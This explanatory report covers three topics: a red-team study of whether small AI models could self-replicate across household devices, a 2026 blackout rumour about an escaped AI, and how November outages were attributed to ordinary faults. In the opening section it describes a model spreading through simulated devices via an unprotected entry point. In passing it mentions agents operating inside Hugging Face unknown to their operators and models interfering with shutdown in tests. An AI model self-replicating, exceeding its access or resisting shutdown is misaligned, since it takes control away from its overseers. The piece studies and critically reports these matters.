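On 12 October 2026, Zhou and Freeman published *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, a study of whether a small AI model could one day spread through badly protected household devices, as a computer worm does. They work for Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which looks for dangerous abilities in AI models. To spread this way, a model would have to find another device, get into it, copy itself there, start running and repeat the process. Zhou and Freeman tested parts of this process separately, and NDTV's *Could AI Infect Your Smart TV?* describes three main experiments.

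| Question | Equipment | Result | Who set up the model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can cheap gadgets run a fairly large model? | 15 Android TV boxes at about $55 each | Google's Gemma4-26B-A4B ran across all 15 together, at 0.39 tokens a second | The researchers |
| Can a small model get AI running on hardware it has never seen? | Nine types of hardware, from small boards to desktop computers | It succeeded on eight | Qwen3.5-9B, a small model made by Alibaba |
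| Can a model spread through a network? | Eight simulated Android devices with an unprotected entry point | It reached all eight in four of five trials and seven in the other | GLM-5.2, a much larger model made by the Chinese company Z.ai |

A token is a word or a piece of one. The 15 boxes would need roughly 17 minutes to write a 300-word answer at 0.39 tokens a second. No single box had enough memory for the whole model, so each held a part of it and passed its results on.

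In the copying test, which did not use the TV boxes, GLM-5.2 copied a different model, not itself. Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic Issues Warning Over Self-Replicating AI* (2026) explains that no TV box could hold GLM-5.2, which worked from a separate server and installed a much smaller Llama model on every device it reached. The Geek's *Anthropic использовала подход Яндекса для изучения угроз распространения ИИ*, a short Russian summary, also gets this right. Even NDTV, which distinguishes the three experiments, wrongly writes that GLM-5.2 "copied itself" across the machines.

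Other writers combined the experiments. The headline of Zhang (2026), *AI学会「寄生繁殖」了，Anthropic 用 15台破电视盒子养活大模型*, said that AI had learned "parasitic reproduction" and that Anthropic had kept a large model alive on 15 junk TV boxes. Each half refers to a real experiment, but together they suggest that the model on the boxes was reproducing. *Anthropic предупреждает* (2026), a Russian news story, explicitly confuses the two, saying that the experiment took place on the 15 boxes and then giving GLM-5.2's results from the eight simulated devices. Its headline also says that AI worms "will" seize smart televisions and robot vacuum cleaners within six to 12 months, while the article says only that such a swarm "may" be ready by then.

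A headline can be wrong even when the article under it is accurate. The title of Wallstreetcn's *Claude团队又搞事* (2026) describes AI copying itself into smart appliances entirely on its own, but the article explains that people had put the model on the TV boxes by hand and that the copying happened in an isolated network. The headline of La Nouvelle Tribune's *Anthropic alerte sur des IA capables de se copier seules* (2026) calls AIs "capable" of copying themselves onto cheap boxes, but the article quotes the researchers' warning that their test overstates what would work in reality.

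Reuters made the smallest changes, in a story that The Straits Times published as *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres*. Zhou and Freeman wrote that small models can complete "many of the individual steps" of replication. In the Reuters version, they could complete "the many steps needed", which sounds like all of them, although the next sentence says that they struggled with the full sequence. Zhou and Freeman also predicted that small models will match GLM-5.2's level in the simplified tests by the end of the year if they keep improving at their historical rate, and that small replicators "may be possible soon after". Reuters kept the condition about the rate of progress but left out the simplified tests, so in its version small models would be able to replicate by the end of 2026.

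Zhou and Freeman made some of these mistakes easy. Their title says that models "may be capable" of self-replicating, which sounds like a claim about today's models, but they write in their first sentence only that small models "may be months away from being capable enough". They also describe GLM-5.2 as capable of "end to end replication", a confusing phrase for a test in which the model doing the work stayed on its server. Freeman wrote of such replicators on X that "whatever we do, they're coming!", a remark that Freedom Bunker quotes. A reporter who read only the title and the post would have had good reason to write an alarming headline. The paper is more careful. According to *A language model on the computer that runs my lights* (Saxton, 2026), Zhou and Freeman call their results an upper bound, because they had left the entry point without a password, and they state, "We don't yet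 have a full rogue replicator".

On the day the paper came out, Ravid Shwartz Ziv, an AI researcher at Anthropic's competitor Meta, posted an accurate list of its limits, including the slow speed, the simulated network, the unprotected entry points and the separate server. He concluded that the work was interesting engineering but not yet evidence of AI worms spreading in the real world.

Townhall quoted him and correctly separated the box experiment from the copying test, but then played down the copying test too much. It called the test a case of "zero security", as though no real device would be so exposed. But Volny.centrum.cz's *Umělá inteligence jako domácí virus* reports that some cheap boxes of this kind leave the factory with the same entry point open, and that the operators of Kimwolf, a network of hijacked devices, had exploited such boxes. Kimwolf infected more than two million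 devices. Townhall also wrote that a model cannot yet run on a smart appliance, but Saxton ran a very small one on the cheap computer that controls the lights in his house. The model was no threat to anyone; it followed his rules for a while and then tried to switch on a garage light that doesn't exist.

Townhall ended by assuring readers that AI does not "randomly go rogue" and remains "firmly within human control". Two small laboratory experiments can't support such a general claim, and by October it was hard to reconcile with the summer's disclosures, including that OpenAI's agents had spent more than two days inside Hugging Face without their operators' knowledge.

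The remaining worry is that models are getting better at these tasks. A small model's success rate at setting up AI on a new device rose from 45% to between 61% and 84% when it could read notes left by earlier attempts, according to Volny.centrum.cz. Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* covers a separate study of AI systems that break into a computer and copy themselves there. Within 12 months, the rate of success from start to finish rose from 6% to 81% for Anthropic's most advanced models and from 0% to 33% for OpenAI's. The experts Live Science consulted still thought it was too soon to panic.

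A replicator on household gadgets would also be weak and slow. Volny.centrum.cz reports Anthropic's estimate that a network the size of Kimwolf could run about 133,000 copies of a model, with the combined power of at most 40 or so data-centre chips. A smaller model would need 28 to 51 hours just to get the AI running on a new device. The difficulty for defenders would be the lack of a central machine to switch off. There is a precedent for cleaning up such a network one household at a time. La Nouvelle Tribune reports that after the Mirai outbreak of 2016, internet providers that quarantined infected customers cleared 92% of infections within 14 days, compared with 74% where customers received no notice.

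For now, the models that can spread in the simplified test are too big for the gadgets, and those that fit usually fail. Zhou and Freeman expect that gap to close by the end of 2026. Readers can check the forecast in January 2027 by seeing whether a model with 30 billion parameters or fewer has matched GLM-5.2's result on the same eight simulated devices. A match would confirm the forecast, but showing that such a model can spread outside a laboratory would require a test on a real device with a real owner and a password.

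## How a rumour without a source spread: 17 November 2026

Two weeks after Zhou and Freeman published their study of household gadgets, a rumour started with no study, talk or company document behind it. According to the rumour, the whole world would lose electricity, the internet and access to its bank accounts on 17 November 2026, for 72 hours in some versions and three months in others. A TikTok video with over 17 million views presented the blackout as a way to kill an AI that had escaped, but no blackout happened on 17 November.

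### From post to post

Perfil, an Argentine newspaper, traced the rumour through public posts. On 26 October the owner of @GodsBurnt, a cryptocurrency account on X, wrote that 17 November would be remembered as "The Great Blackout", and gave no source. On 31 October the owner claimed to have talked to the smartest person they knew. They wrote that hackers would get into everything on the internet, and that the internet would stay off worldwide for three months while a super-advanced AI repaired it. That post got more than 3.6 million views.

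The next day a user in Guarulhos, Brazil, translated the post into Portuguese. He presented it as information from the "deep web", the part of the internet that search engines don't reach, but admitted in the second line that his source was unconfirmed. His version passed 5.4 million views, one and a half times as many as the original. The story then spread to TikTok, Instagram and WhatsApp, and reached Argentine news outlets between 10 and 13 November.

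The rumour also reached Russian-language Telegram channels on the evening of 2 November, according to Krakobit's *Hackers will wipe the banks and switch off the internet* (2026). By 5 November, Kazakhstan's emergency ministry was telling people that it had issued no warning about an internet shutdown. Hindustan Times' *JD Vance says ‘we don’t see a crisis coming down’* (2026) reports that FEMA, the US emergency agency whose alert test had become part of the story, did not publicly say there was "no secret emergency" until 16 November.

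The rumour can be traced no further than the smartest person an anonymous account holder knows. As with the unnamed lab head in Andrew Yang's story, nobody else can question this person.

### Where did it start?

Other fact-checkers give different starting points for the rumour. Krakobit attributes the first post to a Brazilian X user called Wesley. Lenta.ru's *Стало известно происхождение слухов о глобальном отключении интернета 17 ноября* (2026) reports that the American fact-checking site Snopes starts with 16 September, when US authorities announced a test of the Emergency Alert System for 17 November. The Cypriot newspaper Politis (2026) reports that the French broadcaster France 24 also starts with that test, then blames cryptocurrency accounts. Mediafax's *Blackout pe 17 noiembrie* (2026) reports that the Italian fact-checking site Bufale Un Tanto Al Chilo says the theory is based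 on the idea of an AI out of control.

Krakobit's answer is the easiest to reconcile with Perfil's. Wesley wrote in Portuguese, cited an unnamed source on the dark web and admitted that the information was unconfirmed, all of which fits the user in Guarulhos. Krakobit probably found the translation and mistook it for the original.

Snopes and France 24 explain where the date may have come from. But the announcement of 16 September didn't mention a blackout, so somebody must have invented that part. @GodsBurnt or the unnamed friend probably knew about the test, though they could instead have taken the date from an episode of *The Simpsons* that shows it on screen. FEMA's reminder about the test cannot have started the rumour, because FEMA posted it on X on 28 October, two days after the first post.

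The technology failures of mid-November helped the rumour grow but came too late to have started it. Krakobit published its first article about the rumour on 4 November, before Microsoft's services failed on 12 November and US flights stopped on 13 November. The affected organisations attributed the failures to technical faults. ABC News' *Misinformation about a FEMA test leveraged distrust in Spanish-speaking communities* (2026), an Associated Press story, quotes Rafael Olavarría of the Digital Democracy Institute of the Americas (DDIA), who said the rumours "exploded online" after airports and banks went offline. Northern Public Radio's *No hay pruebas de que ocurrirá un apagón mundial* (2026), a fact-check by the Spanish-language service Factchequeado, describes the rumour as circulating after the flights stopped, which is true of its peak but could easily be mistaken for its beginning.

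Perfil therefore has the best answer to who first made the claim, because its post is the earliest anyone has found. An earlier one may exist in a private chat or on a deleted account.

### The AI changes sides

In the post of 31 October, the AI was making repairs. Hindustan Times' *‘Blackout’ conspiracy theories spread amid planned emergency alert system test across US* (2026) reproduces an English text, still circulating in mid-November, which said the internet would be down "while an advanced AI system fixes vulnerabilities across the network".

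By 13 November, another version of the rumour presented the AI as the threat. Red Uno (2026), a Bolivian broadcaster, describes a TikTok video by @lacriptadelmisterio1 ("the crypt of mystery") that had passed 17 million views. In this version, an AI had escaped onto the internet and could copy itself to computers, phones and smart televisions, and the 72-hour blackout was the supposed remedy. The idea also spread to Facebook, where a reel with over 57,000 likes listed an "AI takeover" among the things that might happen on 17 November.

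Nobody has documented who made the switch. Stories about AI copying itself onto television boxes had been in the news since 12 October, so the smart televisions may come from there, though Red Uno doesn't mention that study. The remedy resembles one that circulated in July 2024, when a faulty CrowdStrike update crashed computers around the world and people shared an old World Economic Forum video about a "cyberattack with Covid-like characteristics". The video warned that only disconnecting millions of devices would stop such an attack from spreading, according to Legit.ng's *Conspiracy theories take off after global IT crash*. Some versions of the November rumour also promised a "COVID 2.0". The resemblance is close, but it does not prove that anyone borrowed from the earlier story.

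Red Uno lists real research that people attached to the TikTok version, including a 2026 study from UC Berkeley and UC Santa Cruz, which found that models interfered with shutdown in some experiments, and Anthropic's tests of models facing disconnection. Both tested models in staged situations.

The escaped-AI version claims that an AI is copying itself from device to device and that somebody will cut the world's power on 17 November to stop it. The power stayed on, which refutes the second claim but not the first, since an AI could escape without anyone planning a blackout. As with Yang's story of self-replicating code, nobody has produced a sample, so the first claim is unconfirmed and extremely improbable. A blackout would also have made little sense as a remedy, because a file stored on a phone is still there when the phone is switched back on.

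### True facts with no connection

Olavarría thinks the rumours spread widely because they were "anchored in things that are real". Most of those things were public documents.

| What people attached | What it was | What it lacked |
|---|---|---|
| US alert test, 17 November, 2:20 p.m. Eastern time | A one-minute message on US radio and television, which the law requires at least every three years | Any effect on power, phones or the internet |
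| EU advice to keep 72 hours of supplies | General advice for any emergency; the European Commission presented new guidelines on 3 November | A date; the guidelines also appeared after the rumour |
| *The Simpsons*, "It's a Blunderful Life" (2023) | A power cut in Springfield, with 17 November in Lisa's diary | A year, or any place outside Springfield |
| FORTRESS America, 30 September | A Pentagon programme to keep the US military supplied during disruptions | Any plan to cut civilian power |
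| US emergency order on the power grid, 26 August | Measures against risks from foreign-made equipment | Any mention of a blackout on 17 November |

*Emergency alert test today is real. A blackout is not*, a local news explainer, is the source for the two American government documents. One post that Politis reproduces adds a 1960 paper on population growth, "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, AD 2026", and the Book of Revelation. The post's writer admits having no proof that the events are connected.

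None of these facts makes a blackout more likely. FEMA would have held its test whether or not a blackout was coming, so the test's likelihood ratio is 1, the same as for a copied post. The facts still persuade people, because anyone who checks the test, the advice and the episode finds that all three are real.

Fact-checkers made the *Simpsons* claim harder to dismiss by disagreeing about whether the episode gives the date. Krakobit wrote that it names no date. IBTimes UK's *Did the Simpsons Predict a Blackout on 17 November?* (2026) says that the diary does show 17 November, but no year. A believer who had read only Krakobit could find the scene, see the date and decide that the fact-checkers were lying. Lenta.ru's summary of Snopes has a better reply. The fictional blackout begins six days before Thanksgiving, which was 17 November in 2023, when the episode first aired, but is 20 November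 in 2026. The writers were presumably using the 2023 calendar.

### Sellers

Some of the people spreading the rumour had something to sell. Wilkins (2026), in *Conspiracy Cranks Are Having an Absolute Field Day*, quotes the anonymous account Whale News Daily, which told readers their bank balances would drop to zero and advised them to hold "crypto on a device that isn't connected to the internet". Politis reports that other posts urged people to withdraw their savings and convert them to cryptocurrency. A CNN analysis, summarised in Asharq Al-Awsat's *كيف تضخّم خوارزميات التواصل مخاوف الأميركيين من الأعطال التقنية؟*, adds that people who post alarming claims can also benefit from views, sales of emergency supplies or support for a political agenda.

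The posts are good evidence of a motive, but they don't show that the motive started the rumour. Perfil quotes no sales pitch from @GodsBurnt's first two posts. Krakobit also found contradictory cryptocurrency versions, one in which only Bitcoin survives and another in which Bitcoin becomes worthless. The second would be an odd claim for a seller to spread. No published figures show how many readers moved money.

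### Lost caveats

It would be natural to assume that the rumour grew because translators dropped the warnings. In the two most-viewed posts that Perfil and Red Uno describe, the reverse happened. The Portuguese translator added an admission that his source was unconfirmed, and his version outperformed the original. The TikTok video included a warning that the story was a rumour and a conspiracy theory, and over 17 million views followed. A disclaimer may protect the person posting more than it protects the audience. (Perhaps it even helps, since "unconfirmed" can sound like "secret".)

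Caveats did disappear later, when journalists retold a report about bots. On 19 November, Sabin (2026) reported in *Bots amplified conspiracy theories and panic about recent tech outages* that suspected bots accounted for roughly 30% of posts promoting conspiracy theories about the outages. The operators were unknown, and the firm behind the figures could not quantify foreign involvement. Vzglyad's Russian story, *Треть постов с теориями заговора о компьютерных сбоях в США написали боты* (2026), used "suspected" only in the text, under a headline stating that bots "wrote" a third of the posts. Rothman (2026) kept "suspected" but added "foreign" in the headline *Suspected Foreign Bots Fuel Conspiracy Theories and Panic Over Tech Outages*. The summary of his article also extends the finding to the "supposed global blackout", a rumour that Sabin's article doesn't mention. Both changes happened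 within a day, and someone who read only the two headlines would believe that foreign bots had written a third of the posts.

### Feeds and headlines

In NBC Palm Springs' *Social Media Algorithms Fuel Conspiracy Theories Amid Recent Tech Outages* (2026), media analyst Brian Stelter argues that social media algorithms promote sensational posts and show more of them to anyone who engages with the subject. Someone who watches one video about a blackout then gets five more and may think everybody is talking about it. This explanation is plausible and fits the view counts, but it is an expert's opinion about how feeds work in general. Measuring the effect would require the platforms' records of what they recommended to whom.

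The evidence on the press is better. DDIA collected over 2,200 Spanish-language posts and articles from 11 to 17 November that forecast a worldwide outage. Together they had over 95 million views and 6 million interactions. They spread furthest when "mainstream and clickbait-style outlets" pushed them with alarmist headlines, which the articles underneath often debunked. Many people therefore met the story through a news organisation. This doesn't mean that a news headline persuades more people than an anonymous post, because established outlets have large audiences for everything they publish. DDIA's finding also covers only the final week, when the rumour was already more than two weeks old.

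Krakobit's article debunks the rumour, but its headline begins "Hackers will wipe the banks and switch off the internet for three months". Readers can tell that something is wrong only from the second half, about who started the scare, which they may miss if they are in a hurry or their phone cuts the headline short.

Some of the checking was also weak. Hindustan Times supported its verdict with an answer from Grok, the chatbot built into X, which it said had "fact-checked" the rumour. A newspaper that relies on a chatbot's answer has not checked the claim itself. Grok was right this time, but after the shooting of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025, it had wrongly identified a 77-year-old retired banker living in Toronto as an arrested suspect, as East Idaho News' *‘Cancer on our society’* (2025) recounts.

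### How a firm counted the bots

A bot here is a social media account run by a program. Sabin's figures come from PeakMetrics, a company that monitors social media. It examined discussions of six outages and classified posts as conspiracy-related or not, and accounts as likely bots or not.

| Outage | What PeakMetrics counted | Share from suspected bots |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Conspiratorial posts | 26% |
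| Workday (office software) | Conspiratorial posts | 34% |
| Workday | All other posts | 27% |
| Bank of America | Conspiratorial posts | 31% |
| Chase | Posts linking the outage to other disruptions | 28% |

Only Workday has a comparison figure for ordinary posts. Suspected bots made up 34% of the conspiratorial conversation there, but they also made up more than a quarter of the ordinary conversation, a difference of seven percentage points. Without that comparison, the 34% could give the false impression that bots were concentrated in the conspiracy theories.

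The firm has found similar shares on unrelated subjects. Axios' *Bots fuel social media discourse about ICE in Minneapolis* (2026) reports about one-third for posts about an immigration crackdown, and PeakMetrics' *Human Led. Bot Amplified. The Tylenol–Autism Conversation* gives nearly 30% for posts on X about a painkiller. So this firm's method may usually give about 30% for a heated argument on social media.

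According to the January article, PeakMetrics looks at posting patterns, repeated content, the age of an account and its coordination with others. These are sensible clues, but frightened people also repeat content when they paste the same warning into every group they belong to. A panic could therefore raise the measured share of bots even if the number of bots stayed the same. The best sign of automation in Sabin's article is a batch of identical posts connecting Microsoft's outage with the departure of Nvidia's chief executive and bank failures in Japan and Paraguay, but people could have copied and pasted those too.

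Sabin gives neither the number of posts nor the method's error rate, and the error rate can greatly change the estimate. Suppose the method catches 80% of posts by bots. If it also wrongly flags 5% of posts by people, a result of 30% means that bots wrote about 33%. If it wrongly flags 20% of people's posts, the same result means that bots wrote only about 17%. These error rates are invented, but mistakes are likely. Ali Ünlü, a researcher quoted by East Idaho News, says generative AI has made it hard even for experts to tell whether they are dealing with a person or a bot.

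The bots' share of posts also doesn't measure their influence, because thousands of automated posts that nobody reads count for more than one video with 17 million views. In the Tylenol case, PeakMetrics found that bots had not created the story and that their activity trailed just behind each surge of human interest. Its spokesperson told Sabin that most of the bots in November were "gaming the platforms' algorithms", which suggests the accounts were chasing attention. Sabin wrote that bot networks fill gaps in information "to manufacture panic", but the data don't show that purpose.

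Automated accounts probably added to the noise about the outages. It is unconfirmed whether they helped spread the rumour of 17 November, because PeakMetrics measured a different conversation. Even in that conversation, accounts that the firm did not suspect of being automated wrote about 70% of the conspiratorial posts.

Stories about bots can also be false rumours. In October 2026 Ukraine's president said that strikes on the data centres of the Russian company Yandex had reduced the number of bots on social media. Others soon claimed that bot activity supporting a German far-right party had fallen by 56%. Mother Jones' *Drone strikes didn’t take out a Russian bot farm* (2026) explains that the strikes had interrupted web crawlers, which are also called bots but index pages for a search engine. One analyst compared the reach of posts by 76 of the party's politicians with their usual reach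 and found only ordinary daily variation. Perfil's article on the blackout cites a figure of 53% for bots' share of web traffic, but that figure counts automated visits to websites and doesn't show who writes posts.

### Fabricated footage

English-speaking users also saw a video of President Trump announcing a 90-day blackout. Albeu's *How fears of a global blackout on November 17 took hold* reports that its makers altered a real news conference of 9 November to make him say things he never said. AP traces some of the English-language claims to a fabricated video of this kind. The video gave the rumour a source who seemed to be in a position to know, which the October posts lacked. In March, VERA Files' *FACT CHECK* (2026) had examined a similar fake, an AI-generated reel announcing a power shortage of up to three months in the Philippines.

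Videos of runaway machines had been circulating since September. The ones Lead Stories examined show a humanoid robot in a blue hospital gown sprinting through a city, chased by police, with captions styled like live television news. One post said, "This isn't staged. This isn't a demo." Another showed the robot knocking over a popcorn cart, scoring a goal and falling into a flower seller's bicycle. Garbled text shows that the videos are fake. One road has "ARECN" painted on it, with the R upside down, and a shop is called "Policeice".

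Some of these posts carried hashtags such as #AIVideo, so not everyone was trying to fool people, but hashtags are as easily lost as satire labels. No study links the robot posts to the November rumour. They may have made an escaped AI easier to picture, though a language model's escape would show up as an entry in a server log.

### Earlier research, and the limits of one case

The best-known study is *The spread of true and false news online* (2018) by Soroush Vosoughi, Deb Roy and Sinan Aral. They followed about 126,000 stories on Twitter, now X, from 2006 to 2017, and used the verdicts of six fact-checking organisations to tell true stories from false ones. False stories were 70% more likely to be passed on, and true stories took about six times as long to reach 1,500 people. False stories still spread further and faster after the researchers removed suspected bots from the data, so they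 concluded that people were mainly responsible for the difference. The false stories were also more novel, and replies to them expressed more surprise and disgust.

The November rumour fits the study's findings, since it was new and frightening, and people seem to have written the posts that Perfil traced. But the study covers only stories that fact-checkers had chosen to examine, on one platform where people passed posts along to their followers. TikTok's software picks most of what its users see, so a video there can reach millions of people even if few of them share it.

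More recent papers add detail but don't settle what drove this rumour. *The future of conspiracy theory scholarship* (Trauthig, Martin and colleagues, 2025) includes digital platforms, generative AI and influential figures among the things that help conspiracy theories spread. All three played some part in November, but a list that broad would fit most rumours of 2026. *Unmasking Superspreaders* (Kramer, Greve and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of account that spread conspiracy theories on X, influential people who post them at unusually high rates and bots designed to amplify them. One famous post doesn't make @GodsBurnt a superspreader by that definition, and somebody would have to go through the rest of the account's posts to find out whether it is one.

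Older blackout rumours suggest that the newest drivers aren't necessary for such a rumour to spread. In 2017 a woman in Michigan warned in a Facebook video of an electromagnetic pulse across North America from 4 to 6 November. WFAA's *VERIFY* (2017) found that she had misread a notice about an amateur radio exercise that would simulate a power cut. Her video had nearly six million views, years before anyone could generate a convincing video at home. Two years later the same dates were frightening people again, according to WUSA9's *VERIFY*. In 2026 *It is false that a 9-day global blackout will occur* debunked a rumour, spread in several languages, that blamed a July blackout on a secret plan connected to the UN's Agenda 2030. The November 2026 rumour followed the same pattern but blamed a new culprit.

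A single case cannot show how much each driver contributed. Sellers, feeds, newspapers and perhaps bots were all active in the same three weeks, and then a series of real failures hit banks, email and airports. Without those failures, the rumour might have faded by 12 November, or it might have grown anyway. View counts also do not measure how many people believed it. One of the posts that Politis reproduces is a joke about a man with 400 cans of beans and no opener, and its views would count towards the total.

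Perfil could trace this rumour because it had become famous, which also creates a selection problem. Other accounts must have announced other catastrophes in late October, perhaps just as confidently and also without a source, but almost nobody saw those posts. Comparing them with this rumour could show whether the crypto pitch, the escaped AI or the date of a real test affected its spread. Researchers would have to collect such posts as they appear, before anyone knows which will reach a million views.

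## How a claim is refuted: the outages of November 2026

Between 12 and 17 November 2026, outages hit Microsoft's email, US air traffic control, several American banks, a classified network at the National Security Agency (NSA) and some of Apple's services. These outages kept the blackout rumour going, and many people online blamed them on a rogue AI. Entrepreneur's *A Wave of Tech Outages Hit 450 Million People in 6 Days* reports that every affected organisation denied a hack. The explanations they gave to support the denial ranged from a detailed technical account to a single phrase.

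### Three ways to refute a claim

The simplest way to refute a claim is to show that the event did not happen. This works best when the claim names a time and place that anyone can check. On 17 November, for example, people did not need secret records to see that the lights were still on.

The outages did happen, so this method can only remove details from the story. For example, people complained that Apple Pay had failed on 17 November, and Downdetector, which collects such complaints, received about 2,300 at one point. But IBTimes UK's *Apple Blames Internal Update After Outage Hits iCloud and Apple Pay* notes that Apple's consumer status records listed no separate Apple Pay outage. The complaints don't show that the payments network went down.

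Another method is to show that something else caused the event. The other cause must be enough to explain what happened, and it must make the claimed cause unlikely. Finding a software bug doesn't meet this standard by itself, because attackers exploit bugs. An investigator also has to show what triggered the bug.

The remaining method relies on missing evidence. An agent that broke into a bank would normally leave connections in the bank's logs and commands in the records of whoever ran it. If a search finds neither, the claim becomes less likely, by an amount that depends on how thorough the search was. Let *d* be the chance that the search would find traces if the claim were true. Finding nothing then multiplies the odds of the claim by roughly 1 − *d*. A search with a *d* of 90% cuts the odds to about a tenth of what they were, while one with a *d* of 20% cuts them to about four fifths.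 If nobody has searched, the odds don't change.

A laboratory's statement that it has "no evidence" of an incident therefore means little until it has checked its logs. Anthropic could honestly have said this on 22 July, the day before it started reading the transcripts that contained its models' break-ins. Similarly, Bryan Bedford, the head of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), said on 14 November that there was "zero evidence of anything AI-related", according to IBTimes UK's *Did AI Cause the Microsoft Outage or US Flight Groundings?* (2026). The FAA had grounded the country's flights the day before. Later findings supported him, but his statement was weak evidence when he made it, because investigators were still trying to identify the defective equipment.

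### What a denial is worth

A bare denial is the weakest evidence against a claim. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 95% of companies with an ordinary fault would deny an attack, and that 80% of companies that had been attacked would also deny it. A reader who put the chance of an attack at 10% before the denial should put it at just under 9% afterwards.

A denial with a reason is somewhat better than one without, because it commits the company to a specific story that an employee or regulator could later show to be false. But the reason can be as short as "a software bug", which gives outsiders nothing to test.

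A technical post-incident report gives times, quantities and the order in which parts failed. Customers know when their email stopped and engineers know what they repaired, so many people could contradict a false report from their own memories and records. If 90% of companies with an ordinary fault would publish such a report, but only 5% of attacked companies would risk faking one, the reader's estimate of the chance of an attack falls from 10% to less than 1%.

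The company still chooses what goes into its report, so an outside investigation ranks highest, provided the investigators can decide which records to examine and can publish what they find. A parliamentary hearing ranks lower because politicians can make an official answer awkward questions in public, but they don't inspect the equipment.

### Microsoft: a defect from July

Microsoft has published more than the other four organisations. It gave customers a preliminary report within days, and Windows Central's *Microsoft's Outlook outage came down to a perfect storm* (2026) confirms that the full report is now available.

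The fault was in Microsoft's gateway servers, which handle network traffic for services such as Outlook and Teams. In July Microsoft began installing a fix for these servers, but the fix contained a new bug. The company calls the problem "lock contention". iTnews' *Microsoft says three-month-old bug behind global M365 outage* explains that many tasks queue for the same shared resource, and work stalls while they wait. The fix ran worldwide for more than three months without trouble. Microsoft's tests missed the bug because they focused on weaker machines with fewer processor cores, where updates usually cause the most problems, while this bug did more damage on newer machines with more cores.

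El Cronista's *Microsoft explains, step by step, how its major global outage happened* (2026) gives most of the times below, in UTC. The second time listed comes from a Bloomberg story in The Straits Times, *Microsoft bug undetected since July triggered worldwide outage*.

- 12 November, 01:07: An automated system moves Teams traffic to the gateway that also handles Exchange Online, Microsoft's email service. About 14% of the gateway's capacity is already out of use for an unrelated reason.
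- About 16:30: After 15 hours of scattered server failures, American business traffic approaches its peak and Microsoft realises that it has a problem.
- 19:20: Engineers conclude that the trouble is the number of servers out of action, not a spike in traffic.
- 13 November, 07:20: They have reversed the July change on part of the system.
- 14 November, 04:15: Microsoft declares the incident over.

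Microsoft's own safety measures spread the failure. When a server stopped responding, software sent its traffic to healthy servers, which overloaded and failed too. In less than two hours, more than 80% of the gateway's servers were unresponsive. (El Cronista applies this figure to North America only.) When engineers restarted servers, the built-up traffic brought them down again. Undoing recent updates had no effect because the faulty one was months old.

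This explanation meets the standard for establishing a different cause because it identifies the bug and what triggered it, and explains why the outage lasted so long. The repair also supports it, since engineers restored the service by returning the code to its earlier state, which would be an unlikely way to remove an intruder.

Internal Microsoft memos also point to overload rather than an attack. Reuters obtained the memos, and Business Today's *Microsoft sets 1 hour recovery goal after historic outage* summarises them. During the outage, engineers exchanged more than 11,000 messages in 11 chats and still struggled to get a clear picture of the problem. Microsoft's recovery programme, "Code Red", includes ways to shed excess load, divide traffic by region and restart faster, which are all remedies for overload. If Microsoft were hiding an attack, it would apparently have had to mislead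 its own engineers too.

No outside investigator has published a check of the servers or the code, and some points are still open. Barriers between the gateway's regions should have contained the damage, but they failed "due to a separate issue" that Charles Lamanna, the executive in charge, did not describe. It is also unclear whether an AI helped write the faulty fix. Microsoft's chief executive said in 2025 that AI was writing as much as 30% of the company's code, and Hindustan Times' *The big Microsoft outage, AI and a comprehension debt* raised the question during the outage. Microsoft's statement that "AI agents" were not involved doesn't clearly answer it. El Cronista writes that the later report ruled out "the use of AI tools", which could mean tools used to write the fix or tools used by an attacker.

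### The FAA: a router in Arkansas

On the afternoon of 13 November, a technician from L3Harris, the contractor that runs the FAA's telecommunications network, was installing a router at a radio site in El Dorado, Arkansas. The work was part of replacing an ageing copper line with fibre. The network began receiving 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds, which older equipment could not handle. Radio and radar signals became unreliable at 17 of the 22 centres that direct high-altitude traffic, and the FAA stopped departures nationwide until 8:15 that evening.

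FedScoop's *Improper configuration, installation led to FAA nationwide ground stop, administrator says* reports the preliminary findings that Bedford gave a House subcommittee on 1 December. The technician first tried to install the device on 21 October and gave up. When he came back on 13 November, he didn't know that the fibre line he was connecting had a fault, which kept the router from configuring itself properly. He "forced it through", and the router set off a flood of signals on a backup copper line.

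L3Harris had issued its own explanation the evening before. It blamed an incompatibility between two types of router, which the recent change from copper to fibre had made worse. KSL's *Cause of FAA systems failure that grounded flights nationwide identified, contractor says* noted that the FAA had not independently confirmed this.

The FAA emphasises a contractor's bad installation, while L3Harris emphasises equipment that another company made, so each organisation's account favours itself. L3Harris's account may better explain why a router in Amarillo, Texas, installed about three weeks earlier, also malfunctioned, since Bedford's account of the technician concerns only El Dorado.

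But the two organisations agree that L3Harris's work on the network caused the flood. Their agreement is good evidence against an attack, because L3Harris was facing blame for the longest nationwide ground stop since September 2001 and could have deflected it by pointing to an outside attacker. MeriTalk's *FAA Investigates Cause of Nationwide Ground Stop* reports that the network stabilised when L3Harris blocked the El Dorado and Amarillo sites, which also supports the explanation. Blocking the sites was a crude version of the control that Wang and colleagues used in their rebuilt incidents.

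FAA staff examined the equipment at an L3Harris laboratory, so the inspection was not fully independent. FedScoop describes the analysis as preliminary and still under evaluation, and the final report may divide the blame differently between the installation, the faulty line and the routers. In an earlier case, in 2023, a failure in a system that warns pilots of hazards shut down US airports and raised fears of a cyberattack, but the FAA found that contract workers had deleted critical files, according to Texas Public Radio's *FAA head details causes behind November national ground stop* (2026).

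### Chase, the NSA and Apple

On 16 November customers of several large banks reported delays. The delays at Bank of America, Wells Fargo and US Bank involved transactions with JPMorgan Chase, so these outages were largely one outage. Chase blamed a software bug in systems on its own premises and said it had no evidence of a cyberattack. *Homeland Security chief floats AI as the cause of outages* (Lichtenberg, 2026) quotes, at third hand, an FBI official who traced the trouble to a software release that Chase had rolled out earlier that day. This detail is useful, but the official may only have been repeating what Chase had told the FBI. In its public explanation, Chase did not say what the release was for or how it failed.

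The NSA described its outage of 17 November as "temporary degradation during scheduled routine maintenance". Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said that the NSA had been installing a patch for serious flaws discovered a month earlier in PHP, a programming language behind many websites, and that some systems had not restarted as expected. Attack of the Fanboy's *NSA internal network used to share classified information faces an outage* relays his remarks and a CNN report that the agency closed its campus to most employees that night, for unclear reasons.

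One unnamed source told the New York Times that the network had been unstable for weeks, according to Kiss 104 FM's *NSA internal communication system down* (2026). If so, the patch may not have been the only problem. The network is classified, so the public cannot check any of this.

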